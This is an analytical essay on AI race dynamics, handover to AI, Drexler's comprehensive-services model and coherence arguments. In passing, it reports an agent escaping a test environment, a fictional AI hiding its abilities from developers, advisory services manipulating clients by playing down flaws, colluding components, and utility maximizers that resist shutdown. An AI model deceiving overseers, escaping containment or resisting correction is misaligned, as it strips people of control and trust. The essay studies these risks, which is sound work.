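*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard formal treatment. It assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and models how much safety competing teams will choose. Each team has some level of ability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and if it isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team would be as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as the disaster.

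Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing one just below 0.3, and it prefers a nearly 30% chance of a safe victory to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The same reasoning applies whenever the leader goes above 0.2, so the leader stops there and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.4, because the follower would rather lose to a moderately safe rival than win recklessly.

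*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows exactly how far it is behind also knows how much safety it has to give up to win. This result is in some tension with proposals for openness between rivals, but it concerns knowledge of ability, whereas a treaty would mainly need to reveal how careful the other side is being.

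### How much a lead has to be worth

A simpler example with invented numbers shows where the argument relies on a decisive lead. Two developers each choose to be careful, with a 5% risk of an accident, or hasty, with a 25% risk. An accident destroys the whole prize, which is worth 100.

In the first version, the winner takes everything, and only the winner deploys its AI. Developers that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty one beats a careful one 90% of the time. If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100, or 47.5. If only one is hasty, it can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 100, or 67.5, and its careful rival can expect 0.1 × 0.95 × 100, or 9.5.

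In the second version, both developers deploy and share the prize, as long as neither has an accident. They split it equally if they make the same choice. Otherwise the hasty one gets 55 and the careful one gets 45. Two careful developers can each expect 0.95 × 0.95 × 50, or about 45.1.

| Choices | Winner takes all | Shared prize |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47.5 each | 45.1 each |
| One hasty, one careful | 67.5 for the hasty one, 9.5 for the careful one | 39.2 for the hasty one, 32.1 for the careful one |
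| Both hasty | 37.5 each | 28.1 each |

When the winner takes all, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. If they share the prize, being careful becomes the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

Most of this effect comes from the change from 90 to 55, rather than from the sharing. Haste reduces a developer's chance of avoiding its own accident from 95% to 75%. Against a careful rival, haste is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the developer's expected share from 50 to more than 50 × 0.95 / 0.75, or about 63. That threshold is the same whether the share is a chance of winning everything or a portion of the market. The rival's accident risk does not affect the choice, because it reduces the payoffs from care and haste in the same proportion.

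A shared prize would therefore still produce a race if haste brought a 90–10 split, while a contest for the whole prize would not produce one if haste won only 55% of the time. The incentive to race depends on how much advantage a little extra speed gives. An intelligence explosion makes a figure like 90% plausible, because it could turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody can close. If rivals catch up within months, as with most products, 55% looks more reasonable. The size of past gaps between developers is an empirical question and can't be worked out from the payoffs.

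Two other changes would restart the race even with a 55–45 split. First, if the developers believe that haste carries a 10% risk instead of 25%, haste becomes the better choice for both. Second, an accident might mostly hurt other people. Suppose the developer responsible loses only a fifth of its own share, the rival loses nothing, and the public bears the remaining damage. Against a careful rival, haste is then worth about 52 and care 49.5. Companies may therefore race because others would bear most of the harm, even if no one expects to dominate the world.

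### The reply that grants the premise

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the race argument's assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first, but argues that these assumptions count against racing. Under them, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, because rivals have to fear that the leader will be able to destroy them. It also increases the risk of losing control of the AI and threatens liberal democracy in the winning country. These dangers would be as serious as the one the United States hoped to escape by racing.

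They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, and races only out of fear that the other won't. The winner-takes-all example becomes a trust dilemma if losing can be worth something. Suppose each developer values a safe win by its rival at 60. If the rival is careful, being careful is now worth 76 and being hasty about 73. If the rival is hasty, being hasty is worth 60 and being careful only 50. The outcome is stable if both are careful or both are hasty, so the developers need some way to assure each other that they will be careful.

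So Katzke and Futerman are right only if governments weigh the dangers roughly as the two of them do. A government that thinks haste adds little risk, or that regards defeat by China as nearly as bad as extinction, again faces a prisoner's dilemma. Talking to the other side wouldn't help it much, though a verifiable, enforceable agreement might. Cooperation is also possible in other recent models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a series of games about the AGI race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

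People who doubt that there will be a decisive lead have less need of this reply because they have less reason to race, though they may still have some. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticizes national security circles for treating competition with China as a sprint to the first AGI, and recommends preparing for a marathon to spread AI through the economy. A country that came second in such a race would lose some wealth and military strength but would go on competing, so it has no reason to accept a large risk of disaster to be first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning or slowing a race.

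Another RAND paper treats the decisive lead as one of five main uncertainties. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes its reasoning in *Import AI 473*. If the United States can gain and keep such a lead, acting alone may be sensible, but if AI spreads too easily, no single actor can dictate terms to the world. The paper recommends spending money now to keep several strategies available. This seems sensible for a government that doesn't know whether the premise is true, although a country can't easily race at full speed and also preserve the trust it would need for a joint halt.

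### Acceleration without a winner

Many people who want faster AI progress reject the single-agent premise. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that free markets are the best way to organize a technological economy, because no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. It also argues that competition prevents monopoly and that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, adds a theory drawn loosely from thermodynamics, in which growth and adaptation come from decentralized trial and error. Its supporters tend to favor open models and to see central control over AI as a greater danger than AI itself.

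Clark reports that RAND classifies this as the strategy of "Acceleration", which relies on markets, competition and rapid iteration to make AI safe as a byproduct of making it useful. In the most persuasive version of the argument, customers don't want AI that deceives them or breaks things, so companies that sell such AI lose business to ones that don't. Mistakes appear early and on a small scale, and thousands of firms can try different solutions. A regulator or a merged project would have fewer ideas, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

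This argument requires none of the four claims, and it works best if no one can gain a decisive lead. The shared-prize example supports it to some extent, since developers who bear the cost of their own accidents choose care without being told to. The argument holds only if accidents are small enough to learn from and cost enough to those who cause them. An engineered pandemic would be too large to learn from, and an accident would not cost a company enough if its liabilities exceeded its assets. Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles this strategy, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

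Some accelerationists also make the race argument. In another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen dismissed the idea of AI as a living thing with goals, but said the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI. He therefore treated China, but not AI, as a unified agent. A supporter of markets can consistently fear a powerful authoritarian state, but the remedy may then include export controls and government projects, which fit poorly with a preference for decentralized trial and error.

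### Three endgames

The premise had reached company strategy by October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes them in more detail. In the first, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce safety rules and inspect the leading developers. In the second, named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or pool their research in an international consortium. In the third, named after Yudkowsky, one developer would build self-improving AI, gain overwhelming economic power and use that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs".

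The third endgame is a pivotal act by a company. Altman reportedly favored the first and said of the third, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He also told staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind its competitors.

These two positions are compatible. A company can sincerely reject domination by a single firm and still race because it fears that a less scrupulous firm will achieve it first. If every leading developer reasons this way, they all race toward an outcome that none of them wants. The defensive version of the race argument therefore needs a weaker assumption than the original. Each developer only has to think that a rival might gain a decisive lead, even if none plans to gain one or thinks one likely.

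On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

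In terms of the payoff example, a limit that everyone obeyed would reduce the gain from rushing. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A shared rule would spread that burden across developers. But the limit would apply to each model individually, and a model's perplexity would not reveal what a million copies could do together.

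The post also undermines the race argument's assumption that the winner will control its AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, an owner could win the race with a well-behaved AI and still not control it.

Amodei had moved in a similar direction two months earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and safety work needed time to keep up. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would finally seek agreements with authoritarian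 ones. He says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead. The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety and has the same weakness, which is that the time available depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they also slow down.

### Handing control to one AI

The debate over handover, in which people would deliberately let aligned AI systems run the world, again treats the AI rather than its owner as the single agent. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

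The essayist Scott Alexander defends a version of the idea. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he distinguishes successionists, who think AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, from handoverists, who put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander describes several arrangements, from a "Parliament of Angels" to one he calls "God", in which people ask a fully aligned AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. This last arrangement is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, established by consent. It requires a unified, goal-directed AI with lasting control, but not a decisive lead.

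It is hard to know how many people hold this view. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories accepts some form of it, and a higher share of people in core roles at the laboratories. Her estimate is an informed impression, not a survey result, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay. Amodei recently denied that he or Anthropic supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that one can reasonably infer support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

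Handing control to an AI fits poorly with the national race argument. If the winner means to give control to an aligned AI that looks after everyone, whether the alignment works matters much more than which country builds the AI. A racer who expects to remain in charge worries instead that an AI capable enough to win the race will be too capable to control afterward. Parekh rejects the choice between rule by an AI and rule by the race's winner, and expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

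## What is the comprehensive-services alternative?

Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for people, which raises the questions of how they would keep improving and who would direct them. Drexler had already tried to answer these questions in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, the services include developing new services, and no single system has to be generally intelligent.

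An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and in bounded time. A short definition on the Alignment Forum (Sotala, 2020) gives superintelligent translation as an example, although it would require detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science. Agents that work in separate episodes and finish each one also count as services.

### How AI research could speed itself up

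Drexler's central argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a few at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks.

The first step is an assumption, but anyone who expects AGI already accepts something like it, and the other steps follow almost trivially. The argument matters because, if it is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't require any system that rewrites itself or has a goal beyond some piece of research. Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

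These tasks include inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are loosely connected, and none requires a system that is good at everything. When Drexler was writing, researchers were already using machine learning to find better network designs and training rules, though people still had to choose the range of designs to search. Each improvement adds to a shared stock of tools for the next round of research, so the technology as a whole improves itself without any single component having to do so.

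Drexler warns that a focus on full automation distracts people from what partial automation can do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the tasks ten times as fast. The project then takes 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI can do 95 days' worth, the project takes 14.5 days and research goes almost seven times as fast, but the five days of human work are now a third of the total. The three steps show that feedback is possible but not how fast it would be, since that also depends on how quickly those last human tasks disappear and whether new ideas become harder to find.

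Drexler uses the takeover stories themselves to answer the objection that a self-improving agent might appear first and overtake the research community. In Bostrom's sequence, for example, the AI becomes good at designing AI before it becomes good at strategy and persuasion. At that point, its developers could use it to build other AI systems as part of ordinary development work. Sealing the whole process inside one agent would not make it simpler, because the agent would have to do everything a research laboratory does and also run itself.

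This is persuasive about what is possible but less so about what will happen, because it depends on developers knowing what their system can do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable hides its abilities, so its developer, Galvanic, never gets the choice. Drexler expects highly capable systems to come after less capable ones that developers have already learned to train and use, which makes a complete surprise less likely but doesn't rule one out.

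### The parts of the model

Drexler starts with a behavior that somebody wants and asks how to produce it, whereas most discussions of advanced AI start with a system and ask how it will behave. Software engineers already work Drexler's way. A program that plans delivery routes might get its traffic forecasts from a second program, and the route planner's developers need to know only what to send the second program and what it will return. The client of a service can be a person or another service, and the provider can change its methods without the client noticing.

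The model also separates developing a service from using it. A translation service doesn't need to contain the tools used to build it. Drexler argues that people overlook this because "intelligence" covers both the capacity to learn and the competence that results. We call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for her competence. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, she could still solve a hard problem. Learning and competence nearly always go together in people, but a developer can release a fixed version of an AI system that performs its task without learning from it.

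Improvement then consists of stable systems building other stable systems. A development service produces a new version of the translator, testers compare it with the old one, and the new version replaces the old one if it is better. An earlier round of development produced the development service in the same way. People can therefore examine each new system before its release, while it isn't changing.

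The new version can learn from every copy of the old one. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, which Tesla was then equipping at about 100,000 a year. Suppose each car drives 10,000 miles a year, and a confusing road layout turns up once in a million miles. A car that learned only from its own experience would encounter it about once a century. A fleet of 100,000 would encounter it about 1,000 times a year. The developer could correct the mistake once, test the correction and send it to every car, so learning would take very little effort per car. An agent that learned alone could hardly compete. This arrangement also puts one developer's software, including any defect the tests missed, into every car.

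Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The pool of services is general in this sense because, when a client wants something that no existing service can do, a development service builds one that can. In his slides, the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS corresponds to the "G" (general) in AGI. So anyone who says that an AGI agent could do a job that comprehensive services could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable.

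Drexler illustrates this with a space in which similar tasks are close together and each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service nobody has built yet. Development services form a second layer behind the first. They cover more tasks but respond more slowly, because the first client with a new kind of task has to wait for data collection and training. Research systems form a third layer, which can search for new designs and training methods but requires even more resources.

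The space might be more than a metaphor. Neural networks already represent words, pictures and products as long lists of numbers, and similar things get similar lists. A system could represent tasks and services in the same way and send each task to the nearest service. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds, and says that the Chinese company Alibaba uses it to recommend products. That shows the matching could be fast, but the nearest service might still do the job badly. He offers the idea as something to try, and thinks the tile picture would still be useful if another method of matching worked better.

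Large jobs also need coordination. Drexler points out that human organizations achieve more than any individual partly because their members know different things. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers and mechanical engineers, and the people who coordinate them use only a little of what each group knows. He expects broad AI services to work similarly, with some services managing others.

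Drexler's most interesting evidence for this comes from inside a single system, a Google translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts specialized in different aspects of meaning and grammar, although nobody had assigned them those roles. Drexler takes this as a sign that division of labor is natural for intelligent systems. But the example supports specialization better than it supports separate systems. The experts emerged from training one network and specialized in peculiar ways, so developers can't necessarily remove one, test it separately and use it elsewhere, as they could with a service.

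### Why optimization might narrow a system

Optimizing a system means adjusting it until it scores as high as possible on some measure. Drexler replied to the instrumental convergence thesis by arguing that optimizing an AI for a bounded task removes whatever the task doesn't need. A car optimized for racing, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. On this view, stronger optimization can make an AI less dangerous, though many people expect the opposite.

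For a software example, suppose developers score a translation system's output out of 100 for quality and subtract one point for each unit of computing the system uses.

| Version | Quality | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the sentence | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Also draws on historical background | 94 | 7 | 87 |
| Also plans how to get more servers | 94 | 10 | 84 |

Optimization selects the second version. It keeps the historical knowledge, which improves the translation, and removes the planning, which lowers the score by three points without improving the result. Drexler writes that optimized components of a development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A stronger optimizer would remove useless planning more thoroughly.

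The result depends on the scoring rule. If computing were free, the second and third versions would tie at 94, and nothing would remove the planning. If the score counted every translation over the next ten years, more servers would help and the third version might win. Drexler says the objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score has to penalize resource use and unwanted effects on people. He thinks these conditions are natural for services. He notes that developers can set the penalty for computing above its market price if they want a narrower system.

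The argument is sound under those conditions, but Drexler's forecast was too strong. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because abilities outside the task use extra resources and optimization would exclude them. But large language models translate, write code and answer medical questions. In a 2023 review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, and that a single general technology was providing many of them. Developers had optimized these models very strongly, but the task was to predict text of every kind, which excludes few abilities.

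### Two worked examples

Google's translation system, the earlier example of an AI with no goal beyond its task, also shows that a task can use a lot of knowledge and still be bounded. Good translation requires knowledge of sports, chemistry, law and human motives, and better translation would require more. Google trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar patterns inside the network, which suggests that it represented something like meaning.

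The training data, the scoring method and the limits on computing defined the translation task well enough that nobody had to write a formal definition of it. The same was true of the systems that searched for better designs for translation networks. This matters because much of the worry about superintelligence concerns the difficulty of stating a goal precisely. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks can be defined this way. Translation is unusually easy to bound, since the client gets the text back and decides what to do with it.

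Engineering design is a harder case, because the result is used in the world. A good design service has to understand the physical world, make plans and talk to people. Drexler notes that these abilities fit the usual description of a dangerous AI, but argues that a design service could have all of them and still consist of parts with limited jobs.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. In an arrangement based on Drexler's, the work might go like this:

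1. A conversational service asks the town council about the site, the budget and who will use the bridge. A second service turns the answers into a technical specification, with figures for length, load and cost.
2. Several proposing services generate thousands of candidate designs, partly from a library of earlier ones.
3. Testing services simulate each candidate and score it against the specification.
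4. Criticizing services look for faults that the specification missed. One might find that the deck will sway when a crowd walks in step. Another, trained to predict what people disapprove of, might warn that a ramp blocks the riverside path.
5. The council gets a few good designs with their costs, benefits and risks, and chooses one or asks for changes.
6. After construction, measurements from the bridge help developers improve the next version of the testing service.

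None of these parts has the job of improving itself or bringing about some overall state of the world. Drexler points out that a single agent with engineering skills would have to do all the same things out of sight, though this arrangement may look complicated. He sees the council's involvement as part of the service, since the purpose is to give people a bridge they want. He also argues that the proposers and critics would find it hard to collude if their training, information and roles differed enough.

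The fifth step could still go wrong if the service tried to influence the choice. Drexler proposes changing what developers optimize the advice for. Suppose one bridge would be worth 80 to the town and the council has a 50% chance of accepting it, while another would be worth 60 and has a 90% chance. If developers score the service only on actual results, a rejected design scores zero, so the first bridge has an expected score of 40 and the second 54. The service recommends the worse bridge. It would also benefit from anything that made acceptance more likely, such as playing down a flaw. If developers instead score each design by the result it would have if accepted, the bridges score 80 and 60. The chance of acceptance no longer affects the score, so the service gains nothing by persuading anyone.

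This removes one reason for manipulation, but others remain. Customers may prefer a service that flatters them, and Drexler expects competition to favor appealing advice over good advice unless something counteracts it. The council's choice also depends on the quality of the assessments it receives. That choice is a strong safeguard for a footbridge, since the council can judge whether a ramp is in the way. It would be a weaker one for a design far beyond human understanding, such as a new kind of AI, because the council would depend almost entirely on other AI services to identify the flaws.

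### How the two models differ

Drexler's services could perform the same tasks as a self-improving AGI agent, but they would be organized differently.

| | Comprehensive services | AGI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where improvement happens | In a development process outside the systems that clients use | Inside the agent, which modifies itself |
| What persists | Tools, pooled data and tested versions; a running copy can stop when its task ends | The agent, with its memories and goals |
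| Who sets goals | Clients and developers, for each task | Its makers at first; after that the agent chooses its own subgoals |
| What people can test | Each component separately, and each version before release | Mainly the whole agent, which keeps changing and may have reason to deceive its testers |

The differences in the table are why Drexler thinks services would be easier to control. A developer can withhold information from a component, limit its size, erase its memory after each task, or compare its answer with a competing system's. Developers can apply these measures from outside the component, without understanding the network inside it. For example, a component that has no information about a subject can't pass that information on, however it encodes its messages.

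Actual systems can have features from both columns. A developer may train a language model on pooled data and test a fixed version before release, as in the services model. A customer may then give the model a memory, access to other software and a broad instruction, and leave it running for weeks. Improvement still happens outside the system, but the system now has a persistent goal. Whether it counts as a service depends more on the limits the customer sets than on how the developer built it.

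### What Drexler does not claim

In his slides, Drexler calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He argues that AI development already produces task-focused systems and could continue to do so up to superintelligent levels. He recommends that developers keep to this pattern because it seems safer and needn't be slower. The recommendation matches what developers already do, which he considers fortunate because people are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that doesn't require them to change direction.

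The description and the recommendation can be wrong independently of each other. If developers build long-running agents anyway, the description is wrong, but services might still be the safer choice. Following the recommendation would then require developers to give up a product they wanted. Much of the 2019 report's appeal is the prospect of gaining safety while giving up little, which depends on the description being roughly right.

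The model allows for fast progress. Drexler thinks the loop that improves basic AI technology could become fully automatic and very fast without people losing control of it. People can participate in the research, which may delay it, guide it by setting objectives and judging the results, or monitor it for signs of danger. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so they needn't slow it down. Applications are different, because they affect people directly and many need human involvement at every stage. The distinction between participating, guiding and monitoring is useful, but if monitoring turned up something worrying, the developer would have to choose between stopping to investigate and maintaining speed.

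Drexler was also less skeptical about computing power than many critics of superintelligence. He estimated that a machine costing about $150,000 in 2017, which could do roughly a million billion calculations a second, already exceeded the basic capacity of the human brain. In one comparison, a program that recognized images about as well as people needed only one hundred-thousandth of the machine's capacity to process ten images a second. If a comparable task takes up a thousandth of the brain, the machine has about 100 times the brain's capacity. Drexler stresses that the fraction of the brain is a guess, but his other comparisons gave ratios between 10 and 1,000. He concluded that once the right software existed, affordable computers could probably run it at faster than human speed.

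Drexler says that AI research automation is compatible with either many independent developers or strong centralization, so the model does not imply that power will be widely shared. If progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that each company keeps to itself, wide gaps could open between companies, and the leader could end up with most of the capability. Drexler rejects the premise that advanced AI must be a single agent, but he leaves open the possibility that one developer gains a decisive lead.

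Finally, comprehensive services include the service of building agents, and he thinks people will likely create AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, though he argues that such agents would add little value. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also lists serious dangers from the services themselves, including their use by people who intend harm. He hopes that services will reach superintelligent levels before capable agents arrive, so that people can use them to study agents, watch for them and defend against them. The first dangerous agent would then face a well-prepared world instead of one with only human abilities. If capable agents arrive at about the same time as these services, much of this advantage disappears.

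### How Drexler has revised the model

OpenAI published its paper on the GPT-2 language model a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, Drexler reviewed how each section of the report had held up. He thought its abstract model fitted AI development quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Developers were using AI to generate training data and give feedback on other models, which is research automation of the kind he had described, but fully recursive research had not yet occurred.

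His largest concession was that general agents seemed easier to build directly than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them. In 2019 he had argued that putting every ability into one system would add complexity for no clear reward. By 2023 language models had shown that one system could have very broad abilities, which he said undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)". This concession also affects his wider argument, since his hope had rested on services arriving well before agents.

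He also found language models strange in ways that neither of the old pictures had captured. They had acquired wide knowledge without having goals, which supported his claim that intelligence doesn't require goals. But they could also play characters with goals, and could propose plans for conquering the world if asked. In the 2019 account, developers would decide whether to build an agent, but a user can produce something like one by prompting a language model.

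Drexler defends the rest by revising his account of where specialization comes from. Developers can adapt a general model to many narrow roles with further training or instructions, so generality makes specialization easier. Several copies of the same model could then act as the proposer, tester and critic in the footbridge example. This preserves the division of tasks but weakens the case for independent checks, because copies of one model may share its blind spots. Drexler replies that developers can make models more diverse through training and prompting, and needn't let them communicate or keep memories. Researchers would have to measure how much diversity this produces.

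In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applied the idea to large and consequential projects, proposing an "open agency" as an alternative to an opaque, unitary agent. An open agency is an organization of people and AI systems in which the AI systems do much of the planning and carry out the plans under human guidance. A related article on "role architectures" argues, as Drexler summarizes it, that language models can readily play the different roles such an organization needs. The emphasis has moved since 2019 from the tile picture's fairly flat pool of services, where each task is matched to a service, to stable patterns of delegation, more like a firm than a market. Drexler considers the newer model closer to how AI was developing.

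The newer name is also a concession that the whole organization may be goal-directed even if its components are not, because an agency can pursue a large project over a long time. Drexler claims that people can see the organization's plans, question them and replace its parts. This claim is about control, and it would still hold even if an observer could predict the organization's behavior by treating it as one agent.

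Drexler has continued the argument in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In the subtitle of his June 2025 essay "Orchestrating Intelligence", he says that even being a generalist becomes a specialized role. This fits general models neatly into the services picture, as coordinators that call on specialists. It also makes the picture harder to refute, because a world in which one general model did nearly everything could still count as a world of services. Testing the claim would require finding out how much of the work the specialists do.

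Another essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, considers where goals might come from. Evolution gave organisms a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants. AI systems also undergo a kind of selection, but developers adjust a model continuously instead of discarding the failures. A good idea can also spread at once between unrelated AI systems, whereas bats could never borrow the wings of birds. The essay argues that by default this process produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. Drexler's 2023 review was less reassuring, warning that competition between AI systems could favor agent-like tendencies and that these systems can evolve quickly. Both statements can be true if AI systems are responsive by default and competition gradually makes them less so, but then the speed of that change matters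 a great deal.

Drexler calls his reframing "additive rather than subtractive", meaning that he wants people to consider systems of services as well as dangerous agents. A summary posted with *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an EA Forum guide to his recent essays, lists questions he leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents, how economic power will become concentrated, and how a world with extremely capable AI could fail.

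## Does greater intelligence make an AI act as one goal-seeking agent?

Drexler expects AI systems to be responsive by default, but an older argument in AI safety leads to the opposite conclusion. According to this argument, a system without one consistent goal will work against itself, and a sufficiently intelligent system will stop doing so. If that is right, AI systems will become goal-directed as they become more intelligent, whether or not developers intend it.

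### The money pump and the utility theorem

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to exchange anything for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers it C for A plus one unit, then B for C plus one unit, then A for B plus one unit. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A and 97 units. After 33 rounds it has A and one unit. The trader can do this without lying, because the agent prefers what it gets in each exchange. Philosophers call this a money pump.

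In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences fit together better than this. It covers choices between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability, and it sets four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
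- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, as long as the other half of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. No such numbers exist for the agent in the money pump, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

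The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned this into a forecast. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) tried to derive the theorem from the premise that a rational agent would not leave itself open to exploitation. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that AI systems will want to be rational, and will therefore turn their goals into utility functions and protect those functions from change. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019) defended a similar link between rationality and utility functions. The reasoning is that an agent will sometimes choose something worse by its own standards unless it maximizes expected utility. A highly capable AI would avoid such mistakes, or at least any that people could notice, because it would notice them too. People should therefore expect it to look as if it maximizes a single utility function. Such maximizers,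 the argument continues, tend to seek power and resist being switched off.

### What the theorem leaves open

Drexler replies that the conditions are too easy to meet. An agent violates them only if its choices fit no utility function, so even a system that does nothing, or acts only once, meets them. A translator is a fixed function from one text to another, so a more intelligent translator gives better translations but gains no new way of being inconsistent. Drexler also imagines a car that steers using superintelligent predictions of what people would approve of. The predictor could have any level of intelligence without preferring any destination.

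The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took this further in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), showing that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a utility function could give a robot one point for every moment in which it does what a robot that only twitches would do, and zero otherwise. Over 100 moments the twitching robot scores 100 and a robot that ever does anything else scores less, so the twitching robot perfectly maximizes expected utility. Nobody can run a money pump on it either, because it has nothing it wants to keep.

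This construction works because the utility function rates whole histories, including the agent's own actions, not just the final state of the world. Even the victim of the money pump counts as maximizing such a function, because we could describe it as an agent that enjoys trading and paid 99 units for 99 enjoyable trades.

The theorem therefore has little content until someone specifies what the agent cares about. If an AI cares about how many chips a factory will have made by 2050, consistency pushes it toward planning, but the theorem doesn't imply that it cares about any such outcome. Shah points out that Omohundro defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro therefore assumed that an AI has goals, although later readers thought he had derived this.

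The same gap affects the warning that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Most slight errors in a function that rates histories are harmless. One of Shah's examples is a function that wrongly approves of a history in which he stubs his toe. The warning applies to functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people value about their lives, and those functions already describe goals. Shah does expect that a system will usually be goal-directed if it maximizes a utility function written out explicitly inside it. A function simple enough to write out probably describes a goal.

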